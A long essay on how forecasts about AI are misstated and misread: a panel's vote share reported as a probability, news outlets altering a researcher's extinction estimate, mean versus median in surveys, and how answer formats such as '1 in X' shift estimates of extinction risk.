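The institute could have kept the prizes and still asked for a probability by asking how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice. The same vote would settle that question. titotal recommends asking it, and also asking the expert directly what she believes and how much of the panel would agree if she turned out to be right.

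In the forum discussion, another of the report's authors defended presenting the results as probabilities, provided that the institute added the words "best match". One version of this defence works. If experts expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", they should also see a 23% chance that a panellist drawn at random in 2030 will choose it. That is a genuine probability, but it concerns a panellist's opinion. It equals the chance that rapid progress is the best match only if panellists judge correctly or their errors cancel out.

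The panel will probably split its votes in 2030, whatever AI can do by then, because people already disagree sharply about what it can do now. The same author mentioned that some people thought AI had reached the "slow" scenario by 2025, while Bouchard put the chance of reaching it by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000.

Karger also argued that the mistake does not much affect the report's five main findings. That seems right, because the 23% was not the only forecast supporting the finding that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. For example, the median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, while Elon Musk had endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by then. titotal accepts the point but notes that people often quote single figures from long reports, and that few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general.

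### Whether the scenarios start too high

Bouchard first objected to the scenarios themselves, and this objection would apply even if the institute had asked for probabilities. Even the "slow" scenario includes AI programmers, dishwasher robots and AI that writes songs as good as a major label's, and the question had no option for less progress. Bouchard suspected that calling this "slow" pushed people's answers upwards, and noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

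The words "best match" resolve part of this complaint, because someone who expects no progress at all can choose "slow" as the nearest option. But they also make each scenario cover more than its description. A world somewhat closer to "rapid" than to "moderate" counts as "rapid" even if no AI has written a prize-winning novel, so the announcement's list of achievements made the 23% sound more dramatic than it was.

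To find out whether the label "slow" changed people's answers, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a lower starting scenario and compare the results.

The complaint that the "slow" scenario was unrealistic now looks wrong, at least for software. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that by late 2025 AI's benchmark scores had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. A year later, AI models often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Household robots are a better example for Bouchard's side. The institute has kept using the scenarios, and in June 2026 it asked panellists when they expected rapid progress, according to its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

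### Vote shares and chances of winning

Election forecasts also involve both shares and chances, and researchers have tested how people read them. A candidate polling at 55% of the vote has a much higher than 55% chance of winning, because she loses only if the polls are wrong by more than five points.

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence* (2020), described an invented US Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Some people saw the expected vote share of the candidate who shared their views, some saw her chance of winning, and some saw both. The vote shares ranged from 45% to 55%, and the equivalent chances from 13% to 87%. Everyone then estimated both numbers. These were the average answers when the candidate was furthest ahead:

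| What people saw | Their estimate of her vote share | Their estimate of her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

The people who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide, while those who saw the vote share expected something close to a coin toss. Across all the forecasts, people who saw a chance of winning were also about 7 percentage points more certain who would win.

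Some participants mistook the chance of winning for the vote share. Overall, 38% gave the same figure for both. Among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it, compared with 2.1% of those who saw both numbers. But people who saw both judged the chance of winning less accurately than people who saw only the chance.

The 87% is a less secure benchmark than it looks. Westwood and colleagues also told half of the people who saw a vote share that it had a margin of error of two points. Taken literally, 55% plus or minus two makes victory almost certain. The 87% is based on a wider spread of about four points, which reflects the variation between single polls rather than the uncertainty in their average. The mismatch hardly affects the results, since people ignored the margin of error, but it shows that converting a vote share into a chance of winning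 requires an assumption about how wrong the polls might be.

In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game for money. Voting cost $1, and each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Players saw both their team's vote share and its chance of winning. They voted about 3.4 percentage points less often when the chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and about 6.9 points less often when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, so the game was a weaker test of its effect.

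The study caused an argument because it suggested that forecasts of a Clinton victory might have kept some of her supporters at home in 2016. The forecaster Nate Silver replied that the experiment had shown people to be underconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman could see no evidence of that, but the table contains some, since people who read 87% put the chance of winning at only 69.9%. The same people overestimated her vote share, so the table has evidence for both sides.

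Gelman accepted that people who see a probability of winning overestimate the margin of victory. Urminsky and Shen had found this with real forecasts in 2016, when people who saw Clinton's chance of winning guessed that she would get 60.5% of the vote, rather than the forecast 52.6%. Gelman was unsure whether this misreading could change an election, because he distrusts claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, and many other things influence whether people vote. In a close race, though, a small effect might be enough.

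He also thought perception was only part of the problem. A candidate polling at 52%, with a margin of error of four points, is in what newspapers used to call a statistical dead heat. If polling errors follow a bell curve, she also has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote. Both descriptions are correct, and even someone who understands probability perfectly has to reconcile them.

### Misread figures and mislabelled ones

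In the election experiments, the forecasts were stated correctly, but readers misread them. The LEAP figure was already wrong when the institute published it, because the institute reported a share of experts as the chance of an event. Several people in the five-city rain survey had made the opposite mistake, thinking that a 30% chance of rain meant "3 out of 10 meteorologists" expected it.

Even a reader who knew exactly what "a 23% chance" means would have been misled about what the experts had said if they trusted the report. An automatic summary under the institute's announcement repeated the mistake from the report, stating that experts gave very rapid progress "only a 23% chance".

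Corrections also reach only some readers. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogged about the panel in December, used the corrected wording, but a copy of the report by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues on the ETC Journal website still has the old wording.

Designers of charts and forecasts can reduce misreading, for example by showing the vote share and the chance of winning together. Catching a mislabelled figure requires comparing it with the question that produced it. In the LEAP report, the figure first appeared on page 7, but the question was on page 104. Printing the exact question beside the result would have let any reader compare them. Surveys that ask researchers for their own probability of human extinction avoid this error.

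## Estimates that AI will cause human extinction

When a researcher states his own probability, there is no survey question to mislabel, but other people can still change the claim when they repeat it. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". About 80 minutes later he got a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which tries to make AI systems act in line with human goals. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces both posts.

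In his second sentence, Hubinger gives a time horizon and makes clear that the number is his own credence. But he gives only a lower bound, since 11% and 60% are both more than 10%. He also doesn't state any conditions, such as AI companies continuing at their current pace.

### How news reports changed the wording

Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) repeated the BBC's version, which kept the words "more than", the ten-year timeframe and the attribution of the estimate to Hubinger as his belief. Several other outlets left out at least one of these details.

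Maxwell's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, leaves out the "more than" in Hubinger's estimate. The article's opening sentence also leaves out the ten-year timeframe and adds "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not written. That phrase makes the number a conditional forecast, so the overall chance would be lower if safeguards might be put in place. Maxwell does quote Hubinger's full post further down.

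The estimate's time horizon changed most as others reported it. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits it. The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) has "within the decade" under the headline and "within the next decade" in the text. The next decade ends in September 2036, but many readers would take "the decade" to end around 2030. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then described it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". That date may come from Coxon's post, which referred to the end of the decade but gave no percentage.

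Moving the date of a 10% estimate from September 2036 to the end of 2030 makes the claim much stronger. If the risk were spread evenly over time, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about a 22% chance by September 2036.

Some writers also changed whose view it was. Fox Business gave the web page for McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, a second title in which a senior official "admits" that the risk "is greater than 10 percent". "Admits" implies that the claim is a fact, so the wording presents one man's belief as something the company knew. tbreak, by contrast, told readers that the figure was a personal assessment, not a company forecast. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero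 chance" of extinction. That is accurate but doesn't indicate how large Hubinger's estimate was, since the phrase would also describe one in a billion.

Many reports, including the BBC's, combined Hubinger's two sentences into the statement that there is a 10% chance AI "could" kill everyone. Literally, this means a 10% chance that AI becomes *able* to kill everyone. Hubinger almost certainly meant a 10% chance that it will, which is more alarming.

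### A risk with no survivors to count

An average for job losses can mislead a care worker because clerks may bear most of the loss. Extinction would kill everyone, so a reader who believes an estimate of its probability can take that figure as her own risk of being killed by AI, with only small corrections. A woman of 90 might well die of something else first, and AI could also kill her in a disaster that most people survive.

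As with the expert's 10% in the country of 1,000 jobs, though, the outcome is all or nothing, which the average doesn't show. A 10% chance of extinction is a one-in-ten chance that nobody survives, whereas more than 7 billion people would survive if 10% died.

The number also has no agreed reference class, and Freitas Groff's starting estimates varied enormously from one class to another. Journalists have supplied their own comparisons. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* compared the figure to a football team's chance of reaching the 2026 playoffs. That conveys how often a 10% chance comes up, but extinction forecasts can't be checked against results every season as football forecasts can. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds that the next generation of aircraft would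 end in catastrophe. According to Axios, people inside AI companies may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside take it as a safety warning.

The two meanings are compatible. Someone who is deeply unsure whether a technology will kill everyone has good reason to raise an alarm.

### Whether the numbers inform anyone

Shendruk calls Hubinger's figure "a hunch with a percent sign" because nobody measured or calculated it. In Shendruk's view, stating it as a percentage makes it seem as authoritative as figures from fields such as weather forecasting and aviation, which rest on long records. Readers have no method to examine, so they end up trusting the speaker's reputation. Pooling many such answers only turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes,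 such as scams that use faked videos of politicians.

Some people who give such estimates acknowledge that the numbers are very uncertain. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Scribner reports.

A defender can reply that numbers show disagreements that words hide. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, and someone who puts it at 0.1% can both say "AI could kill everyone". Estimates with conditions attached show more. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of 10% of the world's population, about five times as high if progress is rapid as if it is slow. The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act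 before the death toll got that high. People can look for evidence on that question, which they can't do with a bare probability.

But numbers reveal disagreement only when they describe the same thing, and those that circulated in September 2026 did not:

| Person | Estimate | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None stated |
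| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated |

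The figures for Irving and Williams are from *Will AI kill us all* (2026), Nanda's is from The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Amodei's, given in 2025, is from Axios. Hubinger and Williams might agree completely, even though Williams seems seven times as worried. If Hubinger accepted Williams's 70% for the case where governments and companies do nothing to slow AI down, and gave that case a 20% chance, it alone would contribute 14% to his overall estimate (0.7 × 0.2), which fits "more than 10%".

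The other defence is that a credence can guide action without a track record. The essay *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that people should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction. It counts a risk as credible if there is even a 1% chance that, within a decade, someone develops technology we can't be confident of surviving. Such a risk would justify precautions and further research. The argument applies equally to someone who puts that chance at 2% and someone who puts it at 50%, because both estimates are above the threshold.

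Critics can reject the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about track records applies to an estimate of 1% as much as to one of 10%, and anyone who thinks the risk is closer to one in a million has no reason to accept the conclusion. However, the lack of data does not show that the risk is small. Shendruk notes that AI has never caused an extinction, but people could only ever observe that they had survived so far, even if the risk were large.

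The critics seem right that Hubinger's number is weak evidence about the size of the risk, but it is good evidence about what a well-placed insider believes. Readers lose that information if editors remove the number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave a warning without a number, posting that he did not know his probabilities for "literal extinction", but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find a path between the bad outcomes. This avoids false precision, but readers can't tell from it whether Wolfe is more or less worried than Hubinger.

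### Mean and median in the 2023 survey of researchers

The best-known survey on the subject is from 2023, before much of the recent progress in AI, and is now mainly of historical interest. Its 2,778 participants were AI researchers, and it included several differently worded questions about extinction. One was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. As quoted there, the question had no time horizon, and it also covered outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future.

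A few high answers can separate the mean from the median this far. Suppose ten researchers answer:

0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. The two most worried researchers contribute 120 of the 162 points. If the most worried researcher had said 99% instead of 70%, the mean would be 19.1% and the median would still be 5%.

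The median describes a typical researcher better. The mean, 16%, is the right figure for someone who wants to give every researcher's opinion equal weight in a bet, but nobody in this group believes anything close to it. A reader who sees only one of these figures could think that researchers are fairly relaxed or fairly frightened, depending on which one it is.

The survey also found that 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or higher. Statements that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance come from the top of that range. The 51.4% figure must come from a different question from the one with the 5% median, because a median of 5% means that fewer than half answered 10% or more.

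"Half of researchers say at least 10%" is very different from "there is a 10% chance". If half say 0% and half say 10%, the average is 5%. If half say just under 10% and half say 100%, the average is almost 55%. Both sets of answers fit the first statement, and neither average measures the risk. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* reported the shares correctly, but under a headline in which the survey "sets the chances" of extinction.

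Some researchers rejected the questions. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the survey because he thought its questions presupposed an existential risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics also declined, the published figures are too high.

### Researchers' main worries and policy views

Karanam describes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* how a team at University College London contacted more than 4,000 AI researchers and avoided asking them for probabilities. In one open question, the team asked what single thing worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

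That headline is wrong in the opposite direction from BroBible's. The 3% is the share of researchers who named extinction as their main worry, and more of them may worry about it. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance could still name misinformation instead, because misinformation is already happening. The 3% also can't be compared with a median of 5%, which is a probability.

The newest survey of researchers, covered in the press in November 2026, found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). People with very different estimates of extinction risk can hold this policy view. One researcher might want a pause because of a 2% chance of extinction, and another because of what AI is doing to jobs. The result is therefore not a reason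 to revise the 5% or the 16.2%, but it does show that unease among researchers goes well beyond the 3% who named extinction first.

### Polls of the American public

In a poll for Politico less than a week after Hubinger's post, Public First asked 2,064 US adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of respondents considered it "almost certain", 20% considered the risk "significant", 26% considered it moderate, and 22% saw a very small risk or none.

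Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, counted everyone in the first three groups as terrified, but the poll question was about the size of a risk, not about fear. Excluding those who chose "moderate" leaves 37%. Landymore also wrote that Kamala Harris's voters were "70 percent likely" to see at least a moderate risk. This is true of a Harris voter picked at random, but someone skimming the article could mistake 70% for the chance of extinction. The LEAP report involves a similar confusion between shares and chances.

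An earlier YouGov poll, from October 2025, found that 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). The two polls used different questions and answer scales, so the rise from 53% to 63% does not show that fear grew.

People who give such answers have little reason to stop using chatbots, even if they sincerely expect extinction, because one person who stops asking an AI to draft emails doesn't noticeably change the risk to humanity. SmarterArticles finds their continued use strange, but it would be strange only if they thought it made extinction more likely.

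### An audience at Harvard

Kestin and Soares asked for percentages instead, in a survey at a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, gave a talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

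Before the event, the median answer to the extinction question was already in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The question was worded nearly the same as the one the researchers answered, but it told people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded". Someone who expects governments to step in could answer 50% to that question and still give a much lower overall chance of extinction.

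Most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend the talk. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to spend an evening at a talk on extinction are not a representative sample of the public, or even of the university.

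After the event the mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median moved up to the 60–80% range, which sounds like a jump of 20 points, but it could move only in large steps because the survey offered seven ranges instead of a blank space. People also became more confident in their answers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of genuine updating, but a persuasive speaker would produce the same result whether or not he was right.

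### What "somewhat likely" measures

The Harvard survey printed a verbal label beside each probability range, including "unlikely" for 5–20% and "possible but unlikely" for 20–40%. By those labels, the 10% estimate that caused widespread alarm in September describes an unlikely event. YouGov did not give respondents percentages for its labels, so one person might have used "somewhat likely" to mean 15% and another to mean 60%.

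Politico's scale has a further problem, because the word "risk" can cover severity as well as probability. Most people would call a 10% chance of rain small, and a 10% chance of extinction enormous. Someone can also be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still doubt that it will. Here are two invented ways of turning the poll's answers into chances:

| Answer | Share of respondents | If people judged only probability | If severity counted too |
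|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| Significant | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Moderate | 26% | 25% | 3% |
| Very small or none | 22% | 1% | 0% |
| Average of those who gave these answers | | 39% | 6% |

The same poll results could come from a public that thinks extinction is quite likely or from one whose average estimate is close to the researchers' 2023 median. Neither column is an estimate, and people answering the same poll may have meant different things by the same words.

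A pollster could narrow this down by asking the same people to say, both in a word and as a number, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by a given date. The numbers would still depend on the format requested, since people have given far lower answers when asked for odds such as "1 in X" than when asked for a percentage.

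## The same risk asked in percentages and in odds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. It then went back to the same group, showed them the chances of some familiar events, and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. This time the median was 1 in 15 million. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the second answer is smaller by a factor of 750,000. (People often call "1 in X" odds, though it is a probability in another notation. A bookmaker's odds for a 5% chance would be 19 to 1 against.)

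### The tournament and its public survey

The survey accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, although the institute paid them to persuade each other.

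The institute recruited the public sample through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. Most respondents came from the UK and the US, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. The follow-up survey gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

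| Median answer | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% (1 in 100) | 0.38% (about 1 in 260) |
| Experts (AI experts for the AI question) | 6% (about 1 in 17) | 3% (about 1 in 33) |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 5% (1 in 20) | 2% (1 in 50) |
| Public, asked for "1 in X" with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

Melton's column *Phew! The Odds of Human Extinction by 2100 Do Not Exceed 6%!* presented the experts' median as a maximum, although about half of the experts answered 6% or more.

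The public's two answers about AI would justify very different policies. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means fewer than 300. But AI made up a similar share of the total risk in both surveys, 40% in the first and 50% in the second. People seem to have been fairly consistent about how AI compares with other dangers, but not about how large any of those dangers is.

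The factor of 750,000 may also exaggerate how much most people's answers changed. Suppose 49 of 100 people first answer 1% and the other 51 answer 5%, so the median is 5%. If the whole first group and two people from the second switch to 1 in 15 million, the median becomes 1 in 15 million, although 49 people still answer 5%. The mean falls only from about 3.0% to about 2.5%. The published medians don't show whether the real answers were clustered like this.

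### Which answer fits the rest of the survey

The public survey also asked for the year in which humans would go extinct, and the median answer was 2500. If that is the date by which people think extinction is as likely as not, and the yearly risk is constant, the chance of extinction by 2100 is

1 − 0.5^(78 ÷ 478) ≈ 11%

That is about twice the 5% that people gave when asked directly. A 1 in 15 million chance by 2100, at the same constant risk, would put the halfway date about 800 million years away. The percentage therefore fits the public's other beliefs far better than the odds do. But people may have pictured one disaster and guessed its date without thinking about probabilities.

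Another answer from the survey suggests caution about all of them. The median estimate of how many people would be born from 2023 onwards was 9 billion. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will have been born by about 2092, four centuries before the public's date for extinction. Williams calls 9 billion too pessimistic even for people who expect extinction in 2500, and notes that the survey did not ask for reasons.

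The odds answer also looks too low by the superforecasters' standards. Their median for extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, was 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. That is about 650 times the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes together, though none of this shows that 5% is right.

### Three explanations for the gap

The second survey changed both the answer format and the information people had seen, so the comparison can't show which change lowered the answers. The order may also have mattered, because people who answer a question and then see a list of tiny probabilities may take the list as a hint that their first answer was too high.

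One explanation is that people asked for a percentage think in whole numbers. Someone who considers extinction almost impossible may type 1 rather than 0.0000067, the percentage equivalent of 1 in 15 million. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100 in which the most common answer was about 1%, though the median was about 15%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gives a related example in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and suggested about 15%.

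Whole-number percentages can't explain the entire gap. If only the people who first answered 1% had given a smaller answer the second time, the median would have stayed at 5%. Some people who first answered 5% or more, when they could have chosen a lower whole number, must also have given a tiny answer the second time.

The examples may also have influenced the answers through anchoring, the tendency for an answer to drift towards a number the person has just seen. After the first follow-up, the institute ran another with the rarest examples removed, and Karger says that several people simply chose the lowest number on the list. They may have believed that number, or used it to mean "as unlikely as anything you can name". In the second case, 1 in 15 million is closer to a verbal answer than a numerical one.

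A study of a different problem suggests that a minority can be especially sensitive to small numbers. People judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of each separate route to it. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 4% chance, the total is 40%, but the small numbers make it seem lower. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. But a small group could have moved the tournament survey's median so far only if many other people were already close to the dividing line.

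The last explanation is that the "1 in X" format itself makes people think of tiny chances. In the forum discussion of the institute's announcement, one commenter noted that people usually see this format in contexts such as lotteries, and percentages in contexts such as elections, where the chances are mostly between 5% and 95%. The commenter also thought that "1 in 1,000" feels larger than "0.1%". That agrees with the medical experiments on how patients react to "1 in X", and it would push answers down, because people would need a bigger X to express "very unlikely". But the effect in those experiments was modest, and it seems far too small to explain a factor of 750,000.

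The "1 in X" format also restricts people who think the risk is high. If X must be a whole number, no answer lies between 1 in 2 and 1 in 1, so a person who thinks extinction has a 70% chance can't say so.

### A four-group experiment

Researchers could separate the effect of the format from that of the examples by randomly assigning people to four groups and asking each person only once. The table shows what the medians would be if just one of the two changes had caused the whole drop.

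| Answer format | Examples shown | Median if only the examples matter | Median if only the format matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | None | 5% | 5% |
| Percentage | Rare events, such as lightning at 0.0003% | 1 in 15 million | 5% |
| "1 in X" | None | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| "1 in X" | Rare events, such as lightning at 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 15 million |

Both the format and the examples probably matter. If the format alone divided the median by 1,000 and the examples alone divided it by 750, the two together would divide it by 750,000, provided that neither changed the effect of the other. But they might well interact, because a list of rare events could have more influence on people who can easily write a tiny number. If the group with "1 in X" and no examples still gave 1 in 15 million, the format alone could explain the result.

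Four groups would still leave some questions open. If people who answer in percentages give lower estimates after seeing rare examples, they may have moved towards the examples, or seeing "0.0003%" may have reminded them that they could use decimals. If "1 in X" alone lowers estimates, the cause could be its association with lotteries or the fact that it lets people answer in whole numbers. A fifth group could answer in the form "X in 100,000", which allows whole-number answers down to 0.001% and has no strong association with lotteries.

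Another forum commenter proposed a smaller test with two versions. One would give rare examples as percentages, and the other would give common events as odds, such as "1 in 6" for rolling a five on a die. The format and the examples would push answers in opposite directions, so the test would show which has the stronger influence. It could not measure either influence separately, because the format and the examples would again both differ between the groups.

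In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) ran three experiments in which people estimated the chances of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the size of the estimates, and showing people the chances of other risks for comparison did not weaken this effect. Neither of those scales uses percentages, so a reluctance to type decimals can't be the only reason format matters. Together with Karger's account of people choosing the lowest example, these experiments suggest that both the format and the examples contributed to the tournament result, though how much each contributed is unknown.

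### Whether experts are affected

If experts are as sensitive to the question's format as the public, the 3% and 0.38% medians for extinction from AI might also be far lower in another format. An institute employee, replying on the forum in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably smaller for people in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought through their views and superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities. The employee added that the size of the effect in the public survey had surprised the team.

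A commenter agreed that experts would be less affected but replied that their answers could still fall a lot. If the public's answers fell by a factor of nearly a million, the experts' answers could fall by a factor of a thousand, which would turn an AI expert's 3% into about 1 in 33,000.

Some evidence from the tournament supports the employee. When asked in percentages about the risk of extinction from AI by 2030, the median superforecaster answered 0.0001% (1 in a million) and the median AI expert answered 0.02%. These groups were willing to use small fractions of a percent, so when they put the risk by 2100 at 0.38% or 3%, they probably meant something much larger than "almost none".

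The experts and superforecasters could still have been anchored. They had comparison numbers too, but mostly high ones: the background notes for the AI question listed seven earlier estimates and survey results, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%.

The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts, despite their expertise. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey that asked either for the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year or for the year by which the chance would reach a given level. A consistent forecaster who says there is a 50% chance by 2060 should also name 2060 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. But the two versions produced different forecasts for every prediction question. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*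 (2024), therefore gave each version of its timing questions to a random half of the participants. These results concern dates, so they don't show how far a "1 in X" question would move a 3% estimate.

As of September 2024 the institute had not tried the "1 in X" question on experts or superforecasters. It had planned to study very small probabilities more generally because, as Avital Morris explained in a 2023 post written with the institute, people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks about them, and then overestimate them. If forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would have governments treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger, which is 1,000 times too high.

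Researchers can test question formats on small risks with known answers, such as the chance of being killed by lightning or by a falling fridge, and see which format produces the most accurate estimates. Karger said in 2024 that an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was finding some formats more accurate than others, based on only a few hundred people at that point. No full results appear to have been published, and a format that works for known risks might not work for an event that has never happened.

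The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 ordinary questions that had been settled by mid-2025, and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. That gives no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or either to a much smaller number. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the tournament study, acknowledges limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

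### Comparison risks and risk ladders

Comparisons are worth showing despite the danger of anchoring, because people often misjudge how common other risks are. *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) found that people overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Someone who has never seen the figure for lightning deaths has little to compare a one-in-a-million risk with.

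A risk ladder is a chart that lists risks in order of size, usually with familiar hazards beside the unfamiliar one. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder* reproduces one for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses. It compares the cancer risk at each radon level with the risk from smoking a certain number of cigarettes a day. The page warns that smokers and non-smokers may interpret this comparison differently. The same radon level might alarm a non-smoker but seem to a smoker no worse than something she does every day.

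Persoskie and Downs found that the one clear benefit of comparison risks was reducing gross overestimates of rare hazards. Estimates for more common hazards changed less. They found no evidence that the comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. Lower estimates of rare risks can be an improvement when the death rate is known, but extinction from AI has no known rate, so a fall from 2% to 1 in 30 million could be a correction or a new mistake.

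Many ladders use a logarithmic scale, on which each step divides the risk by the same factor, often ten. On an ordinary 21-centimetre line from 0% to 100%, a 1% risk is about 2 millimetres from the zero end, and a 0.001% risk is indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic line of the same length, running from certainty to 1 in 10 million, the two risks are 9 centimetres apart, so readers can see that one is 1,000 times the other.

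But the range of the scale can also influence people's answers. If someone has no idea of the risk and marks the middle of the line, their answer is 50% on the ordinary scale and about 1 in 3,000 on the logarithmic one. If the designer extends the logarithmic line to 1 in a billion, the middle moves to about 1 in 30,000.

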